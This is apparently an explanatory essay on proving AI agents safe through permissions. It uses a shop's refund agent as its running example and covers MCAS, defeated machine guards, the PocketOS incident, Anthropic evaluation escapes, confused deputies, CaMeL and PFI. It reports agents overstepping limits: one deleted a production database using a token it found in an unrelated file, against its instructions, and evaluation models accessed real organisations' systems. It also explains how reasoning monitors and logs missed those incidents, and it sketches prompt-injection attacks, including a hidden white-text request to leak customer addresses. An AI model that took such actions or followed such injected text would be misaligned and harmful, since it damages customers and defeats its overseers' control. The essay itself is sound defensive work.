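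Let *R* be the set of states from which the simple controller can always keep the system safe. When the complex controller proposes an action, the decision logic allows it only if every state that could follow is in *R*. Otherwise the simple controller takes over. If the system starts in *R*, it stays there, even if the complex controller is badly wrong. This is the same kind of proof as the one about refund totals, and it doesn't require separate hardware. It assumes a correct model of how the system responds to each action, and decision logic that the complex controller can't tamper with.

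For refunds, the simple controller could put the request in a queue for a member of staff. Waiting a day for £30 would mildly inconvenience a customer. As before, the agent's replies are too open-ended for a proof of this kind.

### The limit on the 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had a software function called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings triggered it repeatedly, and two crashes killed 346 people. MCAS had a limit on how far it could move the stabiliser, but Boeing changed the limit during development.

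The original limit on MCAS was 0.6 degrees and the final one was 2.5, more than four times as much. *MAX’s Return Delayed by FAA Reevaluation of 737 Safety Procedures*, a thread on a pilots' forum, reposts a press article that quotes the Indonesian investigators' finding that the new limit allowed far more movement than the original safety assessment had specified. AirInsight reproduces the final report's conclusion giving the 2.5-degree figure. Boeing had also extended MCAS to lower speeds.

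Boeing rated an unintended MCAS movement as a "Major" hazard because it reasoned that the pilots could counter the movement. According to Bellamy (2019), this rating meant that Boeing did not have to do a more rigorous analysis. AirlineRatings reports that the lower rating also meant Boeing did not test the full 2.5 degrees of movement in a simulator. *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (Los Angeles Times, 2019) reported that the simulator tests never considered MCAS activating several times, and that Boeing assumed crews who did not know the system existed would respond correctly within three seconds.

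The limit applied to each activation separately. After *k* activations, MCAS could have moved the stabiliser by up to 2.5 × *k* degrees, minus whatever the pilots had reversed, until the stabiliser reached the end of its travel. A maximum per refund without a daily total leaves the same gap. In Simplex terms, the pilots were the simple controller, and nobody had established that they could recover from every state that repeated activations might put the aircraft in.

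The US Transportation Department's Inspector General found that Boeing had not submitted certification documents covering the enlarged limit. AIN (2020) reports that the regulator's flight-test staff knew about the change but key certification engineers did not. The official who approved removing MCAS from the pilots' manuals did not know either, according to Insurance Journal (2020). A later review by the same office concluded that Boeing and the regulator had followed the certification process and still ended up with a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS.

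Putting the limit in software was only part of the problem. A mechanical limit can also be too generous, and the investigators faulted MCAS for lacking a fail-safe design and redundancy. But changing a number in a program is easy, and a new mechanical stop would at least have needed a new part and a new drawing, which more people would probably have seen.

### How often people defeat interlocks

Another weakness of physical limits is that the people who work with them often disable them. The German accident insurers published the first large study of this, *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006). It surveyed about 1,000 safety experts and examined about 200 machines in detail.

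*Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006) is best known for its estimate that 37% of protective devices had been tampered with, 14% permanently and 23% temporarily. These figures are averages of experts' estimates in 940 questionnaires, mostly about metalworking firms, not counts of devices. A press notice from the insurers' body DGUV reported the figure as 37% of all stationary industrial *machines*, which is a different claim, since one machine can have several protective devices.

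The insurers ran another survey between 2020 and 2022. In DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, 839 respondents estimated on average that people had defeated safeguards on 27.2% of machines, 10% of them permanently. In wood and metalworking the figure was 39.6%. Most respondents thought the problem had shrunk over the previous decade, but the drop from 37% to 27.2% isn't good evidence of that because the two surveys measured different things. The second survey also recruited people through trade fairs and social media, and their answers varied widely.

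Just over half of the respondents said that a superior in their company had been aware of a defeated safeguard. Where managers tolerated the practice, the estimated share of affected machines was 33%, against 22.9% elsewhere. About a fifth of the respondents had seen the manufacturer's own staff defeat a safeguard. A small British study, HSE's *Identifying the human factors associated with the defeating of interlocks*, found that managers and operators of computer-controlled machine tools regarded the practice as normal, though its sample might not represent the industry. EUROGIP's *Germany* (2022) reports an estimate of about 10,000 injuries a year from defeated safeguards.

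Safeguards can get in the way of a task, and people who defeat them usually aren't being reckless. In the later German survey, 63.3% of respondents named fault-finding as a task for which people most often defeat safeguards, and 52.1% named setting up the machine. A worker may need to watch a moving part up close when the machine runs only with the guard door closed. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) explains that many machines, including fairly new ones, have no safe way to do such jobs.

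The shop can expect the same pressure, and a software limit is often easier to remove than a bolted guard. If an engineer can't reproduce a failed refund under the agent's normal permissions, the quickest solution is to give the agent an administrator's credential for the afternoon. A test version of the payment system, with invented customers and no real money, would give the engineer much less reason to do that. Users who switch off an agent's permission prompts are responding to a similar annoyance.

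### Equivalents for an agent with no moving parts

The shop can put the refund agent's limits somewhere the agent's software doesn't control, even though there is no turntable to lock. The easiest way is to run the agent and the check on separate machines. A shop that uses an outside payment company already does this. Stripe, for example, refuses a refund larger than what remains of the original charge, and normally sends the money back to the payment method the customer used. Stripe therefore handles two of the shop's main conditions on a computer that the harness cannot log in to. The shop still has to keep its agent away from any credential that allows other kinds of payment.

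Several companies also run each coding agent task on a temporary virtual machine in the cloud, away from the user's own files. A virtual machine usually shares a physical computer with others, so the separation depends on the software that divides up the computer. That software is smaller and better tested than a typical harness, but attackers have broken through it before.

Another approach is to keep *credentials in a separate process*. The agent sends a request without the password, and a small intermediary checks the request, attaches the password and passes it on. Anthropic described such an intermediary for uploads to code repositories when it launched the web version of Claude Code in 2025. The agent's sandbox never contains the user's real access token, and the intermediary checks, among other things, that the agent is uploading only to the permitted branch. An attacker who takes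 over the agent through text it reads can therefore misuse the connection within those rules, but cannot steal the token and use it elsewhere.

Checking the agent's requests matters as much as keeping the limit separate from the agent. Banks keep cryptographic keys in tamper-resistant devices called hardware security modules, which sign data without revealing the key. If such a device will sign any payment the agent sends it, the agent can still send the bank's money to the wrong place, even though it can't read the key.

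*One-way network links* come closest to a traditional interlock. In a data diode, one side has a light transmitter and the other has only a receiver, so no program can send anything back. Nuclear plants and military networks use them. The shop could use one to copy its order records to a separate machine for the agent's lookups. If the lookup tool accepted database commands, those commands could then damage only the copy and could not create a refund in the live records. But refund requests and replies would still need another route out, and a diode that carried customers' e-mail to the agent would also carry any malicious instructions in it. Public examples of language-model agents working behind data diodes are hard to find, probably because most agents need to send something out to be useful.

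Businesses already widely use *limits set at the bank*. Card issuers offer virtual cards with spending limits that the issuer enforces when it authorises a payment, and a company can give such a card to an agent as easily as to an employee. For refunds, the shop could open a separate account with no overdraft and have a person move £5,000 into it each morning. Once the account was empty, a bug in the shop's payment rule could not cause any more refunds that day. An automatic top-up would remove this limit, and somebody might add one for convenience after the account ran out of money on a busy day.

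## What if the permissions in force are not the ones that were analysed?

In logic, an argument is *valid* if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. The shop's argument about refunds is valid, but one of its premises is that the payment system is running the rule somebody analysed. Logic can't establish that, so somebody has to check the payment system. In two incidents in 2026, people believed that an agent's surroundings ruled out certain actions, but they were wrong about the surroundings.

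### PocketOS

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental firms. On 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry, a coding agent deleted the production database that the company's customers were using. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

The company's founder, Jer Crane, gave his account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing a routine task in *staging*, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes. It ran into a credential that didn't match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. To do that it used a token, which works like a password for programs, that it found in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed every other operation in Railway's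 programming interface, including deleting volumes. A single call deleted the volume in nine seconds, along with its backups, which Crane says Railway kept in the same volume.

The Railway token within the agent's reach was meant for domains, but it allowed far more than that and also worked outside staging. Crane says he would never have stored it had he known. Anyone asked beforehand whether the agent could destroy live data might reasonably have said no, because the agent was working in staging and the only Railway token it could reach was for domains.

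The agent also had instructions not to run destructive commands unless a user asked for them, but instructions in a prompt do not limit what an agent is able to do. When Crane asked for an explanation, the model wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. It gave this explanation after the deletion, so the explanation is weak evidence of the cause. Whatever the cause, the permission argument would have failed, because its false premise was about the token.

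Railway's own post, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, broadly confirms this. Abdelwahab writes that the token had account-wide access, the broadest kind Railway offers. Crane had complained that every Railway token could effectively do anything. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, limited to a single workspace or project, but concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious.

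Abdelwahab describes the narrower tokens as limited to as little as one environment within a project, but he mentions no limit on which actions they allow there. A token restricted to staging would have protected the live database. But if PocketOS needed to manage domains for its live service, even the narrowest suitable token might have been able to delete the live volume.

Reports conflict about whether PocketOS got its data back, but Railway restored the database after a couple of days from off-site backups that the deletion had made to look unavailable. Crane's first post had said that the newest backup he could recover was three months old, and Techzine reported that the data from those months could not be fully recovered. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) reports that Crane and Railway's chief executive each confirmed the restoration and said it took about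 30 minutes once they were in contact. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces Crane's message of 27 April announcing the restoration and describes the data as restored "apparently in full". In the meantime, PocketOS's customers had spent a Saturday rebuilding bookings from payment records and e-mails.

In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, another customer reports deleting the wrong volume on 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS lost its own. A Railway employee replied that deletion through the programming interface was immediate and permanent, as the documentation stated. PocketOS could have learned this from the documentation, but not that a token made for domains could delete a volume.

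### Anthropic's isolated tests

Developers test how good a model is at hacking by asking it to break into a practice network and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic runs these tests without the filters that block hacking in its released products, because it wants to measure what the model can do. The argument that such a test is safe therefore depends on the model's permissions, and its main premise is that the practice network has no route to real systems.

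In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed the records of 141,006 of its own test runs in which a model could have obtained internet access, and published the results on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In six of those runs, a model had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Three organisations were affected, one of them in four of the runs.

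The models didn't need to break out because they had an open internet connection, although their prompts stated that they had none. Anthropic attributes the error to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company whose test environments it was using. *Irregular says 'human oversight' responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* (Johnson, 2026) reports Irregular's explanation and its view that a full test of hacking ability requires internet access. If some tests need a connection and others must not have one, someone has to confirm which kind each environment is before a model starts work in it.

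The earliest of these incidents happened in April, but nobody noticed for about three months, until Anthropic found them on 23 and 24 July. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by the time it published hadn't noticed either.

In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, which had gone unnoticed since January, in records that the first search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, put the total at four incidents and seven runs, all in environments built by the same partner. CBS News' *Another Anthropic model gained access to the open internet, company says* adds that in the January case the model tried eight times to abandon its task, but a configuration fault kept it from quitting. A much wider scan of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious.

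### Anthropic's two readings

In July Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure, meaning a failure to train the models to behave as intended. The prompts had told the models they were in a simulation, so it was arguably reasonable for them to treat the real systems they found as part of it.

A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), Anthropic still blamed operational security but judged that alignment had failed as well. It said the models may have interpreted evidence of a real connection in ways that let them keep believing in the simulation, and that they were willing to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task.

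In its September assessment, Anthropic says it should not have made such strong claims in July about what the models believed, because it had inferred those beliefs from what the models wrote about them. Its researchers had since restarted models from points in the recorded runs and edited the evidence the models saw. Making it clearer that the environment was real did not meaningfully change the behaviour of Claude Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the action.

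These experiments make the later reading more convincing, although both readings are Anthropic's judgements of its own models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate. Anthropic still believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Without that isolation, the outcome depended on each model's behaviour, which a permission argument is supposed to make irrelevant.

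### Four causes, and the checks that would find them

*A credential can allow more than its label suggests.* Crane's token is an example, and the shop could have the same problem with a key named "order lookup" that also lets its holder issue refunds. The remedy is an inventory that records where each credential is stored, what it is for and what it can do, which has to be established by testing.

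PocketOS could have created an empty volume in a spare project and tried to delete it with the domain token. If Railway had refused, that would have been some evidence that the token was narrow. If the deletion had worked, PocketOS would have learned that the token could delete volumes, and would have lost only an empty one. The best time to run this test is when someone creates the credential, before storing it anywhere an agent can read. The test needs repeating whenever the issuer changes its permission system. Customers may not hear about such changes, so it is sensible to repeat it monthly too.

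*An agent can inherit a person's rights.* A coding agent often runs under a developer's account, so it can read the files the developer can, including passwords left over from other work. Abdelwahab says the PocketOS token was on the user's machine. The developer may have good reason to hold all those credentials, but the agent needs hardly any of them. In ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*, Aaron Rose of Check Point recommends giving each agent its own account with minimal permissions. Check Point sells security products, but this advice is just the principle of least privilege applied to agents.

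To find inherited rights, the tester should start a session exactly as the agent would and list every file, stored password and logged-in service the session can reach. On a developer's machine that list can change daily, so a program should produce it at the start of every session. If the agent has its own account that starts with no permissions, the check is needed only when someone grants the account a permission. The shop should be especially careful when an engineer runs the refund agent on a laptop that is logged in to the payment company's website.

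*Environments can be less separate than people think.* At PocketOS, an account-wide token gave access to production as well as staging, and Anthropic's tests had an open network connection to the outside. In both cases, a tester working from inside could have found the gap by attempting what was supposed to be impossible. A tester can check a network by trying to contact an outside server they control, and can check the shop's test system by trying to read and refund a live order, placed for a few pence under an invented customer's name.

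Reading the settings is a poor substitute, because the person reading them may share the misunderstanding that produced them. Reading records of what the model did is also unreliable. Before July, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts afterwards. If somebody had drawn a random 1% of the 141,006 runs, the chance of including at least one of the six would have been

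1 − 0.99⁶ ≈ 6%

A test connection would have exposed the fault even if no model had misused it. Automated readers can also be misled. Anthropic found that a new monitor that reads models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

Environments like these are often rebuilt, so their configuration should be checked before every run. Anthropic now asks its partners to do this before each evaluation. It also asks them to have the model try to escape beforehand, under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. These precautions look justified, since Anthropic's review of its recent evaluations found various other misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to harm outside the sandbox.

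Even a hundred failed probes don't prove that the environment is isolated, because there may be a route nobody tried. Blocking all outgoing traffic by default and listing the exceptions, as Anthropic has done on its computing clusters, gives the tester a short list of permitted routes to examine, although a flaw in the blocking software could still let something out.

*A configuration can change after the analysis.* Boeing, for example, changed the MCAS limit after the original safety assessment. In the shop, somebody might add a fifth tool, switch off a check for an afternoon, or install an update that resets a setting to its default.

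To catch drift, the shop should save its earlier tests and run all of them at every change, including changes that seem unrelated to permissions. If a test fails, the change should not go live. But a change made by the payment company won't trigger the shop's tests. Within days of the PocketOS incident, Railway added a delay to its deletion call. That made the call safer, but a provider can just as easily make a call less safe, so the shop also needs to run the tests on a schedule.

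### Choosing the interval

Suppose a fault appears at a random moment, and every *T* days the shop runs a test that would detect it. The fault lasts *T*/2 days on average before the test finds it, and at most *T* days. At 1,000 messages a day, a weekly test would let the refund agent handle about 3,500 messages on average before the fault was found, and up to 7,000. An hourly test would cut the average to about 21. Once written, these tests take little effort to run, so there is seldom a good reason to run them only weekly.

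A better way to set the interval is to work out how much harm the agent could do between two tests if the limit were missing. For example, if an agent could pay out £20,000 in refunds in an hour after its daily cap silently stopped working, the cap would need testing far more often than once a day.

The safety case should record when each test last ran and on which version of the system. "The lookup key cannot issue refunds" then becomes "the lookup key could not issue refunds on 3 May, with version 12 of the payment software". The dated claim is less impressive, but readers can easily see when the evidence is out of date.

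Some harms happen too fast for periodic checks to prevent, however frequent the checks are. The agent at PocketOS did its damage in nine seconds, and if the token had arrived on the machine that afternoon, even an hourly inventory of credentials would almost certainly have run too late. When a single call can cause the harm, someone has to test the credential before the agent can reach it.

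## Do harmless tools stay harmless in combination?

Suppose the shop has run all its tests, and the refund agent holds exactly the permissions that somebody analysed. The agent can still leak private data by combining three tools that each look harmless on their own. The mail tool only brings text in, the lookup tool reads order records but cannot send them anywhere, and the reply tool sends text but cannot read anything private. With all three, the agent can read a stranger's e-mail, look up another customer's order and put that customer's home address in its reply.

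The attack takes one message. It might ask about a late parcel and add, in white text, that a privacy audit requires the agent to list the names and addresses on the last fifty orders. The shop allows every call the agent would then make, so checking the calls one at a time would block none of them.

### Permission and authority

Miller (2006), in *Robust Composition*, a dissertation on combining programs that may not trust each other, explains this kind of problem by distinguishing permission from authority. In his example, the program Alice has permission to write to a computer's password file. The program Bob does not, but it has permission to send messages to Alice, which writes whatever text Bob requests. Bob therefore has the authority to write to the file, although anyone who inspected Bob's permissions would find nothing wrong. The stranger who e-mails the shop can act through the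 agent in the same way that Bob acts through Alice.

Miller compares several ways of checking that Bob can never affect something. Looking only at permissions is unsafe, even if the check covers every permission Bob might later acquire, because it misses what Bob can do through Alice. Bob's actual authority is intractable to calculate, since it depends on how all the programs involved behave. But we can calculate sets that are certain to contain it:

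actual authority ⊆ behaviour-based bound ⊆ topology-only bound

The topology-only bound assumes that every program may do anything it has permission to do. It never misses a route, but it classes many harmless systems as unsafe. The behaviour-based bound is tighter because it uses what is known about the behaviour of a few chosen programs. A permission argument can include the payment check among those programs, but not the model.

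Miller also notes that Saltzer and Schroeder's "least privilege" could mean either least permission or least authority. The shop has minimized the agent's permissions, but a stranger can still access every customer's address.

### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how a compiler overwrote the billing records at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. The operators had given the compiler permission to write in its own directory so that it could record statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. The billing file was in the compiler's directory, and one user named it as the output file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in that directory.

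The compiler had authority from both the user and its own directory permission, and it had no way to indicate which it was using for a particular file. Hardy observes that the code was correct when written and became wrong, though unchanged, when the operators gave the compiler an extra permission. To foresee the danger, someone would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

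Making the compiler refuse the name of the billing file would not have been enough, because the directory held other sensitive files. Tymshare added a way for programs to choose between their two authorities, but some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred to give programs references that both identify a file and carry permission to use it. Security engineers call these references "capabilities", a term unrelated to a model's abilities. A user who could not write to the billing file would have no such reference to give the compiler.

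Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a variant of the same problem. The refund agent has the shop's authority over the order records but takes requests from strangers, and the harness's database credential is valid no matter who wrote the e-mail. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions are authorised.

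A language model is a worse deputy than Hardy's compiler. The compiler was meant to use one authority for statistics and another for debugging output, and a better operating system would have let its programmer specify which to use for each. A model's text input doesn't separate authorities this way, so the software around the model has to keep the two apart.

### Two rules of thumb

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gave developers a quick test for dangerous combinations of tools. If an agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally, an attacker can easily use it to steal data. An inbox counts as untrusted content because anyone can write to it. A tool can communicate externally by loading an image from an attacker's website or by offering the user a link to click. GitHub's official tool server provided all three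 by itself, so an agent using it could read public issues filed by an attacker, read private code, and publish that code in a proposed change.

The refund agent fails this test. Willison's advice is to avoid the combination altogether, because nobody knows how to stop prompt injection reliably.

The trifecta covers only data theft, so it leaves out other kinds of harm. For example, an attacker could inject an instruction to refund fifty orders without stealing any data, and PocketOS lost its database with no attacker involved.

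Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers more. Until researchers can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not work unsupervised. At a minimum, a person or some other reliable check must validate what it does. Meta's main example is an e-mail assistant much like the shop's agent. Its developer could let it read mail only from trusted senders, remove the private data, or let it write only to trusted recipients unless a person approves the draft. The shop can't choose who writes to it, and the agent is useless without order records, so the shop has to restrict the agent's replies.

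Willison, posting as simonw (2025) in *New prompt injection papers*, objected that Meta's diagram marks the combination of untrustworthy input and the power to change things as "safe". An agent with both can do harm even without access to private data. Meta describes a research assistant that reads arbitrary websites and fills in forms on them, and a malicious page might get it to post spam on somebody else's website.

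Counting an agent's properties within a single session is also risky, because agents may keep notes between sessions. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites an experiment in which a web agent read one manipulated product page and saved the injected instructions to its memory. It later recalled them on other websites, bypassing permission checks. Meta says that its rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, and that a user may confirm a warning without reading it.

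Both rules depend on whether an attacker can steer the agent. A permission argument is meant to hold even for the worst output the model could produce, so it needs a stricter test. If the agent can read private data and send text to anyone, some possible output would leak the data, even if no stranger can write to the agent.

### Tools that run code

The rules of thumb are only as reliable as the description of what each tool can do. Suppose the shop adds a tool that runs Python programs so the agent can calculate partial refunds. If those programs run under the harness's account, they can read the harness's files, including any passwords stored there, and contact any server the account can reach. Removing the reply tool would no longer stop the agent from writing to strangers, because a few lines of Python can send an e-mail.

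The agent can then do whatever the account can do, so the shop has to analyse the account. Another tool adds to what the agent can do only if it uses access that the account lacks, such as a credential stored on a different machine.

*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) gives an example with two ordinary tools, a web search and a command line. A user asks the agent to find the installation guide for some software and follow it. The agent finds a guide in a fake repository, and its commands download and run the attacker's program. The guide doesn't have to override the user's instructions, because the user asked the agent to follow it.

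Some tools run code even though they aren't described as doing so. A database tool may accept any query, a spreadsheet tool may evaluate formulas, and a tool that installs software packages usually runs scripts that come with them. If a tool takes a programming language as input, rather than a form with a few fields, the safety case should treat it as a way to run arbitrary code.

The shop could still let the agent do its arithmetic in Python, in a sandbox with no network connection and no files except the figures for one order. A program running there could calculate the refund and do little else. Inspecting each program before it runs would be a much weaker safeguard, because no general method can determine what an arbitrary program will do.

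### Three results on leaks

A similar limit applies to permission systems. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) describes a system's permissions as a table with a row for each program or user and a column for each file or other object. Each cell lists the rights that the program or user in that row has over the object in that column. Commands check the table for certain rights, then add or delete rights, or create or destroy rows and columns. The *safety problem* is to determine whether any sequence of commands could give a program a right it should not get.

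Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can determine for every system whether a right will leak. Since commands can keep adding rows and columns, the table can act as the memory of a general-purpose computer. Predicting a leak can then be as hard as determining whether an arbitrary program will ever stop.

Harrison and colleagues explicitly leave open the possibility of proving a particular system safe, but Miller complains that people often take their result to mean that nobody can ever decide whether a system is safe. Harrison and colleagues also give an algorithm for systems in which each command makes only one change, though they admit such systems are not very realistic. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li later found an error in the analysis of how hard those simple systems are to check.

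The difficulty disappears when the set of tools is fixed and finite. A system with three programs, four objects and two kinds of right has 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 possible entries, each present or absent. That allows at most 2²⁴ possible tables, or about 17 million, and a computer could search them all. The refund agent cannot change anyone's rights, so it has only one table. But if an agent can create accounts or install tools without limit, the number of possible tables is also unlimited, and the general result becomes relevant again.

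If the rules are simple enough, it is practical to check whether a right can spread even when programs can create unlimited objects. *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security* (Lipton and Snyder, 1977) describes a model called *take-grant*, which represents a system as a graph. An arrow marked "take" lets a program copy the rights of whatever the arrow points to, and one marked "grant" lets it pass on its own rights. Programs can also create new objects and give up rights. *The Sharing of Rights and Information in a Capability-Based Protection System* (Bishop, 1988) shows that the time the check takes grows only in proportion to the size of the initial graph, however many objects the programs might create.

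Bishop also shows that two cooperating programs can pass rights in either direction along a "take" or "grant" arrow. If the shop lets its refund agent take rights from a stock-control agent, it should assume that the stock-control agent could also gain the refund agent's rights.

Daryl McCullough proved a different kind of result in 1988, about information instead of rights. Two components can each satisfy a reasonable confidentiality property, and the system made by connecting them can violate it. For a simple example, suppose program *A* receives *k* confidential orders. Programs *A* and *B* each toss a coin to decide whether to send the other a dummy message. Let *a* be 1 if *A* sends one and 0 if it doesn't, and define *b* in the same way for *B*. Each program then announces whether the number of messages it has handled is odd or even:

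*A* announces (*k* + *a* + *b*) mod 2

*B* announces (*a* + *b*) mod 2

*A*'s announcement alone reveals nothing about *k*, because the coin toss makes odd and even equally likely. *B*'s coin toss also hides whether *B* received a message. But anyone who hears both announcements can compare them, and if they differ, *k* is odd.

McCullough proposed a stricter property that still holds when systems that have it are connected. Designers of military networks faced a related problem, in which an opponent moves data improperly through several computers that have each passed inspection. *Detecting Cascade Vulnerability in Linear Time* (2000) gives an algorithm for finding such routes. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of computers and links when secrecy levels form a single scale.

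For a shop with a fixed tool set, McCullough's result means that certifying each tool separately is not enough. A cautious graph search would have flagged *A* from the start, because *A* receives confidential orders and publishes something. The problem arises when somebody clears a component because of how it behaves, so the more the shop relies on behaviour, the more it needs to analyse its tools connected together.

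### Finding the refund agent's leaks

Bishop gives two rules for how information moves that fit the refund agent well. If a program can read one thing and write to another, it can carry information from the first to the second. If one program can write to something that another program can read, information can pass from the writer to the reader. The shop can draw an arrow for each such route, then follow the arrows from the order records to find everywhere that information from those records could end up.

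| Step | What information from the order records can newly reach | Route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent | The lookup tool |
| 2 | Any e-mail address, and customers' card statements | The reply tool, and the amounts of refunds |
| 3 | The shop's mailbox | People who receive a reply can write back |
| 4 | Nothing new | The mailbox leads only to the agent |

The search found the leak through replies. It also found a leak through refunds, which a reviewer might easily have missed. An attacker who had bought something from the shop could get a refund of £12.07 and learn from the amount that another customer lives at number 1207. In the payment system, this would look like an ordinary partial refund to the right card.

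Four tools can form 11 combinations of two or more, and twenty tools can form more than a million. The shop doesn't have to check these one by one, because any route that some tools provide also exists in the graph of all of them. One search of that graph covers every combination, and the work grows only with the number of items and arrows.

Removing the mail tool would leave both leaks in the graph. A stranger could no longer request another customer's address, but the model could still send it by mistake. Removing the lookup tool would close both leaks but also make the agent useless.

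A better design makes the tools narrower. The harness starts a fresh conversation with the model for each e-mail and keeps nothing from earlier ones. Once a lookup finds an order, the lookup and refund tools reject any other order number for the rest of that conversation. The reply tool has no recipient field and always writes to the e-mail address on that order. An e-mail that doesn't lead to an order goes to a member of staff.

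Suppose a stranger emails about order 4471, which belongs to somebody else. The agent can read order 4471, but its reply goes to the customer who placed the order, and any refund goes to that customer's card. The agent cannot read order 4470, or any other order, in that conversation. Whatever the model writes, these tools do not send one customer's order details to another person. The stranger could still cause the customer to receive a misleading reply.

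This is a behaviour-based bound in Miller's sense, since it relies on the behaviour of the tools and the harness but not of the model. A fifth tool, for updating a customer's e-mail address, would look harmless but reopen the leak, because the stranger could claim to be the customer, get the address changed, and receive the reply.

### Labels that follow the data

This design suits the refund agent because its job is narrow. An office assistant that reads mail, edits documents and contacts suppliers has legitimate uses for most combinations of its tools, so blocking every risky route would leave it with little to do. *Information-flow control* instead attaches labels to data and checks them when the agent uses a tool.

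A *confidentiality label* records who may read something. If a program makes a new value from *x* and *y*, only people who may read both should be allowed to read the result:

readers(result) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

An *integrity label* records whether data came from a trusted source, and a result counts as trusted only if all its inputs were. A tool call can send a message only if the recipient is one of the message's permitted readers.

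In ordinary software, the code determines which inputs affect which outputs, but Kim and colleagues point out that every part of a language model's input may affect its output to some extent. Once the model has read one untrusted e-mail, a cautious system has to mark everything the model writes afterwards as untrusted, and soon the agent can do almost nothing. Shah and Kathrotia describe the same effect when a harness summarizes a long conversation, since one untrusted item makes the whole summary untrusted.

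### How CaMeL works

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Google DeepMind, 2025) introduced CaMeL, which avoids this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans the work. Willison wrote that he had seen alarmingly little progress towards a robust solution before this paper.

Suppose a member of staff asks such an assistant to "send the March invoice to the supplier named in today's meeting notes". A *privileged* model sees this request but not the notes or the invoice. It writes a short program, which might look like this:

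```
notes    = read_file("meeting notes, today")
address  = extract(notes, "the supplier's e-mail address")
invoice  = read_file("invoice, March")
send_email(to=address, attachment=invoice)
```

An ordinary interpreter, not a model, runs the program line by line. When it reaches the line that extracts the address, it passes the notes to a *quarantined* model, which has no tools and returns only an e-mail address. If the notes contain a hidden instruction to delete all the invoices, it may mislead the quarantined model, but the program has no line that deletes anything.

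Fixing the plan in advance does not stop an attacker from changing the data the plan uses. Someone could edit the notes so that the quarantined model returns the attacker's address, and the program would then send the invoice there. CaMeL's interpreter therefore labels the address with its source, the notes, and the invoice with who may read it. Before sending the e-mail, the interpreter checks these labels against a security policy. If the recipient may not read the invoice, it blocks the call or asks the user to approve it.

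The revised version of the paper reports that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks on AgentDojo with provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended system. The guarantee depends on the policies, which somebody has to write. It also doesn't ensure that the quarantined model has read the notes correctly.

CaMeL suits tasks that the privileged model can plan without seeing the data. It handles a request to carry out an e-mailed to-do list much less well, because the plan is in the untrusted text. Christodorescu and colleagues note that it also assumes tools with clear meanings, which mouse clicks lack.

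The refund agent would also need exceptions. The shop learns that a kettle arrived cracked only from the customer's e-mail, so a policy that never let untrusted data influence a refund would block all such refunds. The shop has to decide which untrusted claims to accept, perhaps those for refunds of up to £30. A label showing that a claim came from the customer doesn't establish that the claim is true.

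### What other designs cost

Microsoft researchers built *FIDES*, which, according to Shah and Kathrotia, propagates confidentiality and integrity labels through messages, tool arguments and tool outputs. It stores sensitive outputs in variables, so the model can refer to a result without reading it. The shop's model could ask the reply tool to insert "the delivery address" without receiving the address itself.

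Kim and colleagues' system, PFI, splits the agent into a trusted agent that has the important tools and an untrusted agent that has fewer permissions and reads outside material. The trusted agent gets an identifier in place of the untrusted text. If untrusted data would affect a sensitive action, a guardrail intervenes.

They measured the share of tasks that each agent completed while resisting attack. On AgentDojo, across several models, this rose from 27.84% for an ordinary agent to 55.67% with PFI. On AgentBench OS, where agents use a computer's command line, it rose from 2.63% to 67.79%. No attacks succeeded against PFI on either benchmark, so the remaining 44% or so on AgentDojo were mostly tasks it failed to complete. Some of those failures would have happened without any defence, because the underlying models also make mistakes. PFI's figures are not directly comparable with CaMeL's,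 which come from different models and a different measure.

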